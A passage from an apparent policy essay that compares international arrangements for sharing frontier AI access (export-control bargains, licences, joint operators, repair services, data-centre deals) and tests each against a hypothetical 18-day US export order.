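| Secure Chips Agreement | Control trade in the most advanced chips | Countries without approved rules cannot import them |
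| Allied partnership | Train frontier models jointly | Members share the chips |

The bargain could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This advantage depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found better algorithms or ways to train a model across many scattered data centres.

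#### When a bargain becomes a threat

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that the difference between an offer and a threat depends on what would otherwise have happened. If Kenya has no frontier model and the United States offers one in return for a safety law, that is an offer, because Kenya can refuse and be no worse off. If Kenya already buys chips freely and the United States will stop the sales unless Kenya passes the law, that is a threat. Officials can't describe a threat as a gift, but it can still be justified, for instance to keep chips from a government building a cyberweapon.

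The benefits in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace are offers, but its controls on non-members could take away something they have now. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate, and they prefer a system centred on the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked with Trager on the certification proposal, which relies on export controls. The two positions are compatible if every country can meet the conditions and has a say in setting them, but hardly if one government can change them overnight.

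Each side also wants protection in case the other breaks the agreement. O'Keefe worries that a country could take chips or a model and then leave, so he wants benefits that a defector can't keep. Giving users access to a model without a copy of it solves this problem. A country that gives up its own AI programme risks being cut off by the holder state, so it wants benefits that can't be withdrawn. Sharing control of any cut-off among several states would help. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but he leaves the details open.

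Two limits would make the bargain less coercive. Repairs for hospitals and power grids should not depend on it, because patients need them whether or not their government signs. Someone other than the holder state should decide whether a member has broken the rules. If that person finds no breach and the holder state cuts the member off anyway, the member's obligations should end.

Ending Kenya's obligations would be a weak penalty, since Kenya has no frontier programme to restart. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do much more. O'Keefe notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for advanced chips. If these suppliers cooperated with American export controls only on condition that one rule applied to all members, their leverage would protect Kenya too. Indonesia's refusal to share influenza samples similarly led to contracts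 that covered other countries. But the supplier countries could instead negotiate access only for themselves, which would be much easier.

### A data centre in return for a guarantee

A country that has something a developer wants can negotiate access directly, without waiting for a multilateral bargain. Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap or guaranteed electricity to data centres owned by American companies. In return, the companies would sign contracts to always provide those countries with frontier AI. Both sides could gain, because the developers need more computing power.

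The country could cut the power if the company broke its promise. Suppose a data centre earns $10bn a year. Closing it for 18 days, the duration of the June controls, would cost its owner almost $500m. If the US government ordered the company to break the contract, Leicht expects an angry domestic lobby to object, much as American industry did in June.

The plan could work faster than a treaty because the parties need only sign a contract. The extra computing power would also ease the shortage that keeps other customers out. But the company must obey its own government and would probably insist on a clause excusing it if export restrictions prevent delivery. The country could then shut down the data centre only by breaking the contract itself, and might lose the computing power it still had.

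The guarantee also goes to countries with electricity, land and money to spare. CNAS recommends secure data-centre partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing. A Gulf state can bargain over such terms, but Lesotho, which imports much of its electricity, has nothing comparable to offer. Several small countries could build one data centre together and share its guarantee, but they would need most of the rules that a jointly owned operator needs.

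### The June order under each arrangement

The June order is a useful test of a supplier of last resort because it came without warning and lasted only 18 days. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. If developers had 30 days after release to deposit a model, the supplier would have had neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5. It might have had the older Mythos preview, which the order did not cover and which would have been new to a Kenyan hospital. To protect access to the latest model, developers would have to deposit it before release.

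A certified country would have had a strong case on appeal, since the letter barred all foreigners and cited national security without giving details. A panel would have been very unlikely to finish within 18 days, so the hospital would have needed the right to keep its account during the appeal. A rule based on where an organisation operates would also have been easier for Anthropic to apply than one based on each user's nationality, and the company might then have been able to keep Fable 5 available to more people.

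The repair service could have lost its model even though the letter did not forbid helping foreigners. American engineers could probably still have scanned a Kenyan hospital and sent it the results, because the hospital would not have had access to Mythos 5. But Anthropic switched the model off for Americans too, so the service would have had to wait until at least 26 June, when Lutnick exempted selected partners. American officials would have decided whether the service was one of them.

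The table assumes the Kenyan hospital had already qualified under each arrangement. The hospital could still use older models in every case. AM.ee reports that Anthropic moved new sessions to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model.

| Arrangement | If the operator had to obey the order | If the guarantee survived the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of last resort | No emergency access | The newest deposited model, after a few days |
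| Common licence | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 during the appeal |
| Jointly owned operator | Nothing rented under the order's reach | Its own model, or a rented one it could still run |
| Shared repair service | Fixes already installed | New scans and fixes as well |
| Data centre for access | No Fable 5 | Fable 5, by contract |

A new institution that rents its models and computers from American companies is more likely to fall in the first column. To reach the second, either the holder state would have to accept limits in its own law, or other countries would need hardware and a team that could keep the model running without the holder state's help. A written promise would not have been enough on 12 June.

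### The tests and the readings of equality

The final table shows each institution as if states had set it up with the stronger rules described above, including shared control of any cut-off and a certificate that is enough to gain access. The table also includes the bilateral deal for comparison.

| Arrangement | Covers the dangerous form? | One rule for all countries? | Can supply without case-by-case consent? | Money and staff? | Reading of equality it serves |
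|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of last resort | Yes, hosted use | Yes | Yes, for models already deposited | Modest for emergencies | Enough for each |
| Common licence | Yes, hosted use | Yes, once certified | Yes, if the holder state obeys rulings | Evaluators and help for poorer countries | Same criteria, perhaps an equal say |
| Jointly owned operator | Yes, hosted use | Yes, for members | Yes, if it controls its model and chips | Very high to develop, less to rent | Shares by need, perhaps an equal say |
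| Shared repair service | No, products and protection only | Yes | Only while it has a model | Modest for scans, more for repairs | Shares by need and enough for each |
| Data centre for access | Yes, hosted use | No | By contract, unless the holder state forbids it | Private investment and local power | None |

None of the arrangements is designed to give countries equal shares, and none enables every country to make a frontier model. Even a well-run repair service fails the first test, because its members cannot use the model. A hospital with three technicians and hundreds of unrepaired flaws might still benefit more from the service than from a licence.
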